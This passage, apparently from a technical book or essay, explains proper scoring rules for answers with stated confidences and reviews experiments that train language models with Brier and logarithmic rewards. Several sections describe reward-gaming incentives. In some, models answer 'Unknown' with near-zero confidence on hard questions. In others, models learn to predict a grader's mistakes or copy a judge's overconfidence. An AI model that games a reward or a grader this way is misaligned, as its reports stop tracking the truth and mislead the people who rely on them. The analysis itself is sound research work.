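The reason lies in the slope of the arch of honest expected penalties. The tangent to the arch at p has height S(p, 0) at 0 and S(p, 1) at 1, so its slope is S(p, 1) − S(p, 0). Switching to a slightly more probable answer raises the expected bonus at the rate λ and changes the expected penalty at a rate equal to this slope. For the Brier penalty, the slope is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic penalty, the slope is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus works for every p.

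A larger bonus reduces the problem. With λ = 5, the walrus beats only answers with a probability below about 1.8%, although the best answer to a hard question may be one of those. The organiser could also accept only confidences between 1% and 99%. This bounds the logarithmic penalty, so a bonus of 4.6 is enough, but he can no longer distinguish a 1% chance from a much smaller one.

The Brier version also has a weakness on hard questions. If the best answer has a probability of 0.02, naming it earns 0.0004, hardly more than naming the walrus. A bonus of 2 would raise this to 0.0204. All these results concern the best possible report, which training may not reach. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, use the reward of Damani and colleagues as a baseline and report that it reduces accuracy somewhat in practice.

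### Named answers and a catch-all

The organiser can also find out about the drug company by fixing the three categories "the city council", "a drug company" and "anyone else". The last is a *catch-all*, a single category for every outcome not named in the report. The list is finite, so the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores are all strictly proper for the three probabilities.

The report doesn't show which answers a forecaster has in mind within the catch-all. A forecaster who suspects a charity and one who suspects the speaker's family both report 0.1 for "anyone else". If a charity paid, they get the same penalty, although only the first had the right idea.

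If the forecaster chooses the categories, these scores reward her for being uninformative. She can name nobody, give the catch-all probability 1, and receive a penalty of 0 whatever happens. Naming the council raises her expected logarithmic penalty to 0.67, and naming the drug company as well raises it to 0.90. The corresponding expected quadratic penalties are 0.48 and 0.54.

In *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, Resin (2023) has the forecaster name a fixed number of answers and give their probabilities. The method divides the leftover catch-all probability equally among all the unnamed answers, then grades the completed distribution with an ordinary score such as the quadratic one. Resin proves that the best list consists of the most probable answers with their honest probabilities, and that a longer honest list never has a higher expected penalty than a shorter one.

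With a finite number of possible answers, this needs a correction. Suppose a forecaster gives four funders probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and may name two. If she names the first two, the other two get 0.15 each, and her expected quadratic penalty is 0.665. If she names the first and the last, the other two get 0.2 each, which matches her beliefs and lowers the expected penalty to 0.66. Resin therefore adds a penalty for any list that includes an answer with a lower probability than each unnamed answer receives.

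For an open-ended question, we can let the number of unnamed answers grow without limit. Each one's share of the leftover then shrinks to 0, and the correction is unnecessary. If the named answers have reported probabilities t₁, t₂ and so on, the quadratic penalty becomes

1 − 2tⱼ + Σ tᵢ² if named answer j is correct, and 1 + Σ tᵢ² if none is.

This is the quadratic score for countable outcomes, except that the reported probabilities may add up to less than 1. An honest list has an expected penalty of 1 − Σ pᵢ². That penalty is now 1 if the forecaster names nobody, 0.64 if she names the council, and 0.55 if she also names the drug company. She can choose her own names under this rule, because each possible answer she adds lowers her expected penalty. But she has little reason to keep adding answers for long, since one with a probability of 1% lowers the penalty by only 0.0001.

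When a report names a single answer, this penalty is exactly 1 minus the reward used by Damani and colleagues. Their reward is therefore a quadratic score for a report that spreads its leftover probability evenly over infinitely many other answers, as in the fair lottery. The logarithmic score has no such version, because its penalty for an unnamed answer includes the logarithm of the number of unnamed answers, so the penalty becomes infinite when that number does.

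Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, ask a language model for a fixed number K of different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. With K = 3, an answer that the model believes has probability p, and reports as such, adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This amount rises with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the three answers it considers most probable. An absurd answer, with p = 0, adds nothing.

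This format must make clear whether more than one answer can be correct. In an example from the paper, a model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each. The medical data set accepts several diagnoses for the same patient, so the confidences need not add up to 1, and their total of 1 here does not rule out other diseases. It would if exactly one diagnosis could be correct. Where only one answer can be correct, Puri and colleagues require the confidences to add up to at most 1, and the remainder serves as the catch-all.

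### Lists of claims scored one by one

The organiser might want to know more about the study than just who paid for it. He could ask the forecaster for a list of claims, each with a confidence, and let her decide how many to make. The table gives her expected reward per claim under three reward rules, assuming she reports her confidences honestly.

| Reward per claim | Uncertain claim, p = 0.6 | Obvious falsehood, p = 0 | Obvious truth, p = 1 |
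|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the Brier penalty | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| Minus the Brier penalty | −0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if the claim is true, minus the Brier penalty | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |

Under the first rule, a hundred obviously false claims, each with confidence 0, earn 100 points. A fixed positive reward per opinion is also what made total accuracy infinite in Park and Jung's lotteries. Under the second rule, every uncertain claim loses points on average, so no list scores better on average than an empty one. Under the third rule, false claims earn nothing, but "Somebody paid for the study" earns a full point, and "The study cost money" earns another.

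No other proper penalty would solve this. The expected penalty for an honest report is a concave function of p, and a bonus for true claims adds only a linear term, so the expected reward is convex. It is therefore highest at p = 0 or p = 1, where the claim is certainly false or certainly true. So some claim that requires no judgement always has at least as high an expected reward as any uncertain claim, and a strictly higher one if the penalty is strictly proper. Averaging the rewards instead of adding them stops the padding, but then the forecaster should submit only the claim with the highest expected reward.

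The organiser can avoid the problem by writing the claims himself. If every forecaster must judge the same 20 claims, a reward of 1 per claim adds 20 to everyone's total and changes nobody's incentives. The Brier penalties are then strictly proper for the probability of each claim. He still doesn't learn how forecasters think the claims are related, such as whether they think the study is more likely to be flawed if a drug company paid for it. He also learns nothing about matters he forgot to include.

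To include claims he hadn't thought of, he could collect claims from all the forecasters, remove duplicates, and ask everyone to judge the whole pool. A forecaster who submitted a hundred absurd claims would make more work for everyone but gain no advantage, because her rivals would earn the same points for rejecting them.

He could also pay for improvement on a benchmark. Suppose someone else has already given a claim probability r. The forecaster receives the benchmark's Brier penalty minus her own, so she expects to earn (p − r)² if she reports honestly. If the benchmark gives the council a probability of 0.3 and she gives it 0.6, she expects to earn 0.09. An absurd claim earns nothing if the benchmark also gives it probability 0, so she gains nothing by padding her report with absurd claims or by leaving claims out. But if the benchmark gave every claim a probability of ½, she would earn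 0.25 for each absurd claim. She could also still make the same good claim five times in different words and be paid each time.

### When two answers count as the same

Every format so far needs someone to decide whether an answer is correct. If the records name "Northfield City Council" and the forecaster wrote "the council", a string comparison would mark her wrong.

Damani and colleagues use three kinds of grader. They require an exact string match for one set of factual questions, and for mathematics they use a program that checks whether two expressions are equal. For other questions, they give a small language model the question, the reference answer and the submitted answer, and it outputs yes or no. They restrict their mathematical training data to problems with numerical answers because grading errors can destabilise training.

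The right way to compare answers depends on the purpose. Puri and colleagues count two computer programs as different answers if their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, differ. Two programs can therefore count as different even if they always produce the same output. This suits someone who wants a variety of solutions, but it wouldn't help predict the output.

The organiser must also fix the level of detail. If the grader accepts any true description of the funder, "a public body" is at least as probable as "the city council", and "some organisation" is more probable still. At a probability of 0.99, "some organisation" earns 0.98 under the Brier version, compared with 0.36 for the council. To stop vague answers from scoring higher, he should divide the possible answers into non-overlapping groups before he sees any reports, such as one for each legal entity, and accept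 only answers that identify a single group. A grader who asks whether two answers are close enough may not produce such groups, because 100 may count as the same as 105, and 105 as the same as 110, while 100 and 110 count as different.

Even with clear groups, graders make mistakes. Let a be the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a correct one. An answer with probability p is then marked correct with probability

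g = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The proof by Damani and colleagues covers any yes/no signal of correctness, including the grader's mark, so the best confidence to report is g. For p = 0.6, a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, g is 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56. A forecaster who reports 0.6 loses only 0.0016 in expectation, but over many questions a model trained on these marks would learn to predict the grader's marks instead of the truth.

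If the error rates are the same for all answers and add up to less than 1, the most probable answer is still the best one to name. The organiser can then recover p by computing (g − a)/(1 − a − b), which here is 0.51/0.85 = 0.6.

The repair fails when some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose the drug company was a well-known sponsor of similar studies, and the grader would accept that answer 70% of the time when it is wrong. If the forecaster gives the drug company a probability of 0.1, the grader will mark it correct with probability 0.09 + 0.63 = 0.72. Naming the drug company gives an expected reward of 0.52, compared with 0.31 for the council. She therefore maximises her expected reward by giving an answer she believes is probably wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.72 in it.

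### A single number for a quantity

For a quantity such as the lecture's delay, the organiser might ask for one number instead of a distribution. A summary of a distribution is *elicitable* if some penalty has its lowest expected value only when the forecaster reports that summary correctly. Squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median, as long as the expected penalties are finite under the forecaster's beliefs. For counts, a penalty of 1 for any wrong number and 0 for the right one elicits the mode, the most probable value.

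The variance is not elicitable by itself. If one report is best under each of two beliefs, it is also best under any mixture of them, because expected penalties are linear in the belief. Certainty of 0 minutes and certainty of 10 minutes both have a variance of 0, but an equal mixture of them has a variance of 25. The organiser can instead ask for the mean of the delay and the mean of its square, and compute the variance from them.

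The mode passes this test, because a mixture of two densities that peak at the same value also peaks there. But *The mode functional is not elicitable* (Heinrich, 2014) showed that no penalty elicits the mode of a continuous quantity if the belief can have any density. A density can have a very high, narrow peak that contains almost no probability, so even a large sample of outcomes may include none near the mode.

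*Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves that no penalty can elicit the mode, still assuming we allow only continuous densities with a single peak. Suppose some penalty did. A tiny change can turn a uniform density between 0 and 10 minutes into one with a single peak at 2 minutes, for which a report of 2 must have a lower expected penalty than a report of 8. A different tiny change to the uniform density puts the peak at 8, for which the opposite must hold. Since both changes can be arbitrarily small, the two reports must have the same average penalty over outcomes between 0 and 10.

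The same argument applies to every interval that contains both 2 and 8. Comparing the interval from 0 to 10 with slightly longer ones shows that the two reports must have the same penalty at almost every outcome above 10. Similar comparisons show the same for the other outcomes outside the range from 2 to 8, and a further step shows it for those inside. The penalty then doesn't depend on the report, so it can't elicit anything.

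Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) show in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that the mode can't be elicited indirectly either, so supplementary questions don't help as they do for the variance. The organiser can read the mode off a full density, but two densities with almost identical expected penalties may have modes far apart.

When a report consists of an answer and a confidence, and the question is about a continuous quantity such as a delay, the organiser has to accept answers within some tolerance, such as one minute either way. If only the exact delay counted as correct, every answer would usually have probability 0 and earn nothing. With the tolerance, the forecaster does best to name the middle of the two-minute interval she considers most probable and to state the probability of that interval.

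*Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) calls the mode asymptotically elicitable because the midpoint of the most probable interval approaches the mode as the interval shrinks. This holds at least for continuous densities with a unique highest point.

But a narrow tolerance gives her little incentive. If her belief is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the best answer earns 0.025 with a tolerance of one minute and 0.000007 with a tolerance of one second. Unless the organiser specifically needs the most probable value, he should ask for the median or a few quantiles. If he also needs to know about very long delays, he should ask for a full distribution.

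### Answers nobody has thought of

The true funder may be someone the forecaster never thought of. Philosophers and economists call this *unawareness*. *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) distinguishes two ways of becoming aware of something new: refinement, in which a person divides a possibility she had already considered, and expansion, in which she adds a possibility outside all those she had considered.

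If the forecaster had considered only the council and the drug company, thinking of a charity would be an expansion, and her old probabilities would have left no room for it. With a catch-all, it is a refinement of a possibility she had already included. Many philosophers regard catch-all propositions as defective, but de Canson defends them in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and argues that awareness grows by learning to discern finer possibilities.

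A catch-all is enough for scoring a single report. Every outcome inside it leads to the same penalty, so the forecaster can work out her expected penalty without knowing what those outcomes are. But she can't use the same method to decide whether it is worth spending an hour trying to think of more funders. Pettigrew finds this obstacle when he tries to extend a standard accuracy argument about learning from evidence. That argument compares plans for revising beliefs by their expected accuracy. To apply it here, a person would need probabilities for the possibilities she might come to think of, but as soon as she considers one, she is already aware of it.

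If the catch-all has probability 0.1 and the probabilities of the council and the drug company stay the same, naming answers inside the catch-all during that hour can lower the expected quadratic penalty by at most 0.1² = 0.01. But a new idea may change those two probabilities, in which case this limit may not hold.

A popular proposal, *reverse Bayesianism*, is that the probabilities of the old possibilities should keep their ratios, so the council would remain twice as probable as the drug company. Pettigrew rejects it with an example. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics gives probability ⅓ each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, and reasonably gives each of the four positions ¼. Liberal is now twice as probable as conservative, though she has no new evidence about Jan. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our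 response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence. The organiser therefore can't calculate a forecaster's new probabilities from her old report, and has to ask her again.

People seem to keep the ratios roughly constant in simple cases. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) showed participants 20 draws from an urn containing two prizes, asked for the probability of each, and then added a third prize. On average, the ratio of the first two probabilities hardly changed. Before the third prize was added, the two probabilities summed to about 1 on average, which left nothing for a prize participants had not seen.

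The researchers had not asked for that remaining probability directly. In a second experiment, with coloured marbles, they asked for the probability of "any other possible color", and about a third of the participants still expected an unseen colour after the last draw. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to ask for the catch-all probability explicitly instead of inferring it from the other probabilities.

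Becker and colleagues paid for these probabilities with a method that has the same incentives as the Brier score. A computer draws a number r at random between 0 and 1. If the reported probability q is higher than r, the participant wins a prize if the event happens. Otherwise she wins it with probability r. If her true probability is p, her overall chance of winning is

pq + (1 − q²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (p − q)²/2,

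so misreporting costs half the Brier regret. As with payment in lottery tickets, her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

All of this assumes that the forecaster has an exact probability for the catch-all, but she may be willing to say only that it lies between 5% and 20%. No single number has the best expected Brier score for every probability in that range. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) constructs a strictly proper rule for such reports by including the person who will act on the forecast in the elicitation.

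## Training language models with proper scoring rewards

The results on answer-plus-confidence reports describe the best possible report, but training may not produce it. Several research groups have trained models with proper scoring rewards, and the models' stated confidence usually became much more accurate. The rewards also had effects that the theory does not predict.

### What a correctness reward teaches

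In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes its own responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, for example 8 or 32, and each response gets a reward. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

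For mathematics and factual questions, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the model states. Like the flat fee, this reward gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly. It also discourages admitting ignorance, because "I don't know" always earns 0, while a guess with a 1% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average.

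Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in this way. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. Its accuracy on test questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they then asked for its confidence, its average Brier penalty was 0.37, the penalty a model with this accuracy would get by always claiming certainty. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, its accuracy was 53.9% and its penalty was 0.46, which again matches constant certainty.

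### Adding a Brier penalty

They also trained the same model on the same questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. They prompted the model to answer, analyse what might be wrong with its answer, and then state a confidence. In another comparison, they kept the correctness reward and trained a second model of the same size to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

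In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, among answers with similar confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
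| Correctness, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Despite a calibration error of only 0.03, the trained model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones only moderately well. A model that stated 62% for every answer would have a calibration error of about 0 and a Brier penalty of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24, which is only a little higher than the trained model's 0.21. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained model's calibration error was half that of the untrained model, but still large.

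The reward improved calibration far more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On mathematics, with 15,000 training problems, the combined reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy (72.7% instead of 72.9%). The second model did equally well there, but its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the combined reward. Briefly training the model first on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis improved calibration further, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

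### Accuracy against honesty

In theory, training with the combined reward does not reduce accuracy. But when an answer has probability p of being correct, an honest report earns p² on average, which rises slowly when p is small. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% on a hard question adds 0.0075 to the average reward, while raising it from 90% to 95% on an easy question adds 0.0925. Under the correctness reward, either improvement adds 0.05. The combined reward therefore provides little incentive to improve on hard questions.

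In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they trained models to forecast news events using questions with free-form answers. One question asked who Ukraine's parliament would approve as the next prime minister in July 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, and another discarded questions that the article didn't clearly settle. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, so the researchers had the second model rewrite them and discarded any that still gave it away. This left 52,183 of about 745,000 questions. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecasts worse.

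During training, a small language model judged whether each answer matched the true one. A different model graded the tests, so a forecaster could not score well by exploiting the first grader's mistakes. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers.

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. The first was correctness alone. The second, which they call the Brier score, is the full reward used by Damani and colleagues. The third, their own, uses the same formula but raises the bonus for a correct answer from 1 to 2. The expected reward for an honest report is then p + p², so raising an answer's chance of being correct from 5% to 10% adds 0.0575.

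With a bonus of 1, the trained model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 in about 40% of samples. "Unknown" is certain to be wrong, but on a hard question the model loses almost no expected reward by giving that answer. With a bonus of 2, the share fell to about 4%. Accuracy was also higher, and the score that combines accuracy and calibration was equally good. Rewarding correctness alone led to a negative score, worse than stating a confidence of 0 every time.

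They derive their score by assuming that every unnamed answer has probability 0, which they admit is technically incorrect. The score also follows if infinitely many unnamed answers share the leftover probability equally, so they don't need the assumption.

They trained their final model, OpenForecaster8B, from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B and gave it excerpts from news articles published at least a month before each answer was known. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, it had a better combined score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is fifteen times its size, though some larger models named the right answer more often.

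The loss of accuracy can be larger than Damani and colleagues found. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics with each reward. Replacing the correctness reward with the combined one lowered accuracy on mathematics from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, RL-ARC, recovers part of this loss. The model also reports a second number, its confidence in its reasoning, and the method adds a penalty. The penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two confidences if the answer is correct, and to the squared confidence in the reasoning if it is wrong. With RL-ARC, accuracy was 56.7% for the Llama model and 56.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, whose calibration error on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.20 to 0.16.

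Lee and Lee don't prove that the new reward is proper, and it isn't. If both multiples are 0.5 and the answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is lowest when the model reports an answer confidence of 0.54 and a reasoning confidence of 0.32. Their tests suggest that this preference for understatement, which might help an overconfident model by accident, doesn't explain the improvement in calibration. The lowest calibration error, 0.15, came from using only the penalty for wrong answers. With that penalty alone, the best answer confidence is the honest one and the best reasoning confidence is 0 for every question, so the improvement must come from the course of training, not from a better incentive.

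### Five rules with the same optimum

Yes/no questions need no bonus for correct answers, because someone other than the model chooses the event. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared scoring rules in this simpler setting. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, with summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and tested it on 965 other questions. They varied only the reward, which was the negative of one of five penalties: logarithmic, Brier, spherical and two from the Beta family.

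All five rules are strictly proper, but they weight errors differently. For an event with probability p, raising the report q slightly changes the expected penalty at the rate

w(q)(q − p),

where w is a positive weight function. The expected penalty is lowest at q = p whatever w is. For the Brier score w is constant, and for the logarithmic score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is large near 0 and 1. In the Beta family the designer chooses w directly. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts nearly all of it around one half.

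The second column below compares the weight at a report of 5% with the weight at 50%. The last column is the chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that didn't.

| Training reward | Weight at 5% ÷ weight at 50% | Logarithmic penalty | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 5.3 | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
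| Brier | 1 | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.41 | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 8.9 | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00001 | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | – | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many honest forecasts should be low. Beta(8,8) barely penalizes errors among low probabilities, and the model trained with it had the worst calibration of the five. The logarithmic and Beta(2,8) rules, which put the most weight on low probabilities, produced the best-calibrated models. All the models had a lower Brier penalty than the 0.204 that a constant forecast of 28.5% would have received, so they had all learned something about individual events.

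The smaller differences may be chance, because the table has one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs three times each, the order of the Brier penalties reversed, with averages of 0.1651 for the logarithmic reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward. Runs with the same reward differed from each other by much more than that. The advantage in calibration held on average, at 0.043 against 0.066.

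A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a clearer difference, which held across the three runs. The Brier-trained models used more of the relevant information, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less systematic bias and less random variation. Random variation matters less if a user combines several forecasts. In the original runs, taking the median of five forecasts per question lowered the Brier penalty from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the Brier-trained model and from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the log-trained model.

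### Noise, capacity and clipping

Scoring rules with the same optimum can produce different models because training stops before it reaches the optimum. Each question has only one outcome, which is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 30% of the time, and a model reports 0.3 in some responses and 0.4 in others. Under the Brier score, the report of 0.3 does better by 0.07 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.13 if it does. On average it does better by only 0.01. It takes more than 300 such questions for this average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Turtel and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 32 questions each, or 6,400 questions in total, which is less than one pass through their training set.

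With so little data, it matters which errors the reward emphasises. Under the Brier score, reporting 40% instead of 30% has a regret of 0.01, and reporting 5% instead of 1% has a regret of 0.0016. Under the logarithmic score, the regrets are 0.022 and 0.025. Training with the logarithmic score therefore puts far more relative weight on getting small probabilities right.

More data would not completely remove the difference, because the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters. All questions share these parameters, so a change that improves one forecast may worsen another. The scoring rule determines which trade-offs are worthwhile, as it does when a statistician fits a family of models that doesn't contain the true distribution.

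The training method can make a proper scoring rule improper. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the reports on a yes/no question are close together, their rewards lie almost on a straight line, which slopes upwards if the event happens and downwards if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two slopes equally steep. For an event with probability 0.3, a lower report then scores better than a higher one 70% of the time and worse by the same margin 30% of the time, so training keeps pushing the report towards 0. The linear penalty has the same flaw, since its best report is always 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues leave out the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentives, and Damani and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues leave it out too.

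An unlimited penalty also causes a practical problem, because a single report of 0 for an event that happens would overwhelm everything else in the group. Turtel and colleagues therefore *clip* probabilities, raising those below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowering those above 0.999 to 0.999. The logarithmic penalty then can't exceed 6.9. Clipping is less harmful than mixing a standard distribution into every report, because an honest report still has the lowest expected penalty. But the rule is no longer strict at the extremes, since reports of one in ten thousand and one in a million get the same penalty. Clipping also reduces the regret of reporting 0 for an event with a 2% chance from infinity to 0.04.

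For free-form answers, a logarithmic penalty clipped at these values would need a bonus of 6.9 to keep the most probable answer optimal. According to Damani and colleagues, earlier researchers trained models with a clipped logarithmic penalty or a Brier penalty but no bonus, which can lead a model to give wrong answers with a confidence of 0.

### Replacing the outcome with an estimate

One way to reduce the noise is to reward the model for matching an estimated probability instead of scoring it on a single outcome. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how much their meanings varied. They converted this variation into a probability of error using questions with known answers. They then trained the model to state that probability. The reward was 1 minus the absolute gap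 between the stated and estimated probabilities, with any gap below 0.05 treated as 0.05. The answers stayed fixed during training, so the reward could not reduce accuracy.

On 2,000 factual questions, the calibration error was 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a model trained with a Brier reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 3.15%, compared with 33.28%. The Brier-trained model was slightly better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The comparison may be unfair to the Brier reward, because Jenane and colleagues describe GRPO as using group-normalised rewards and don't mention leaving out the division by the standard deviation. If they kept that division, their Brier model had an incentive to exaggerate.

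The reward never compares the stated probability with what turned out to be true, so it isn't a scoring rule. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the reward encourages it to be confident, because its answers don't vary.

The noise also shrinks if a model outputs a probability directly instead of writing it after a chain of reasoning. A developer can then calculate how the penalty changes with each parameter, without sampling and comparing responses. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) choose this method for a model that sorts legal documents. They note that it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, but without the variance.

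### How much of a distribution a model can report

Turtel and colleagues score one yes/no event per question, and the question defines that event. In the other experiments so far, the event is whether the model's single answer is correct. None of these results shows whether a model can report how likely the alternatives are.

Damani and colleagues checked this indirectly by sampling several responses to each question and adding up the average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be correct, the total should be at most 1. The total was close to 1 on HotpotQA for the model trained with the combined reward, but above 1 on unfamiliar tasks.

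Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers, each with its own confidence. The tasks were medical diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with one or both relevant paragraphs missing, and short programming problems. The table compares this model with one trained to give a single answer and confidence, which they sampled three times.

| Task | Training | Correct answers in three | First answer correct | Calibration error of first answer |
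|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

The model trained on three answers found more correct answers in every task and used less than half as many words for them. In diagnosis, though, its first answer was correct less often. Its separate confidences also don't show how the diagnoses are related.

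HotpotQA is the best test of a distribution because only one answer can be correct. The model's three answers included the correct one for only 27% of the questions, so on average it should have left 73% for answers it hadn't named. Instead, its three confidences tended to add up to 1. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency from earlier training, which the reward did not overcome. GRPO can only compare reports that the model produces, so if nearly all of them add up to 1, training rarely includes a better one. The incentive to report lower confidences was also weak. Stating a third for each of three answers that each have a 9% chance of being correct lowers the expected reward by only 0.06, while finding the correct answer adds 1.

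The trained model therefore recovers only part of a distribution. It lists the main alternatives and, in diagnosis, gives them reasonable probabilities, but on hard questions it assigns almost no probability to the catch-all. The reward covers only three yes/no events, and no experiment here scores a full distribution over open-ended answers.

### Questions that nobody grades

A reward can train a model only on questions that someone grades. For other questions, a developer has to hope that the model's honesty carries over. Chandak and colleagues found better calibration on three general question sets not used in training. But training on free-form questions alone didn't improve forecasts on yes/no questions, so they added 2,000 of those to the final training set. The experiments used fairly small open models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

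Consistency checks can reveal some errors in a model's probabilities before the outcomes are known. Chandak and colleagues tested whether their model gave consistent probabilities to related statements, using yes/no questions about events up to 2028. They report improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of inconsistency in the main text, but their detailed results show overall improvements of 15% and 4%. For an event and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 1, inconsistency grew by 46% and 37% on the two measures. Honest reports of coherent beliefs would pass all these tests, so training had not reached the optimum that strict propriety describes.

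A developer might also use another model as the grader. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 26-billion-parameter judge that reads a solution and estimates the probability that its final answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled solutions, then used its probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, which did not report a confidence. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%.

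The judge was less reliable on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave its solutions an average probability of 0.28, although only 17% were correct. The trained model's accuracy on the standard set was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the answer key was used for training, a gap that could be due to chance. The judge was also overconfident about computer code, where only 74% of the solutions it rated above 90% were correct. If a developer used the judge's probabilities in place of correct answers in a Brier penalty, the model would do best on those hard problems by stating an average confidence of 0.28 instead of 0.17. It would then be rewarded for copying the judge's overconfidence on questions that have no answer key.

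## Testing whether reported probabilities can be trusted

A developer who has trained a model with a proper scoring reward still has to test how good its probabilities are. Suppose the organiser must choose between two AI systems that forecast attendance and delays. He can score both with the rules he used to pay his forecaster, but for a fair comparison he has to make several decisions before he sees any reports.

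### Setting up the test

For each question, the organiser specifies the outcome space and which answers count as the same. The organiser then chooses a scoring rule and states the beliefs for which it is strictly proper. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper for all beliefs about a yes/no event, while the CRPS is strictly proper only for beliefs with a finite mean.

He also fixes the list of questions and the dates on which he will score them. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which could be answered yes at any time but can't be answered no until 2030. If he scored only the questions answered by 2028, every question of this kind that he scored would have the answer yes, and a forecaster would do best to report nearly 100%. The questions should also be about the future. Researchers often test systems on past events, but *AI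 forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcomes can leak into such tests.

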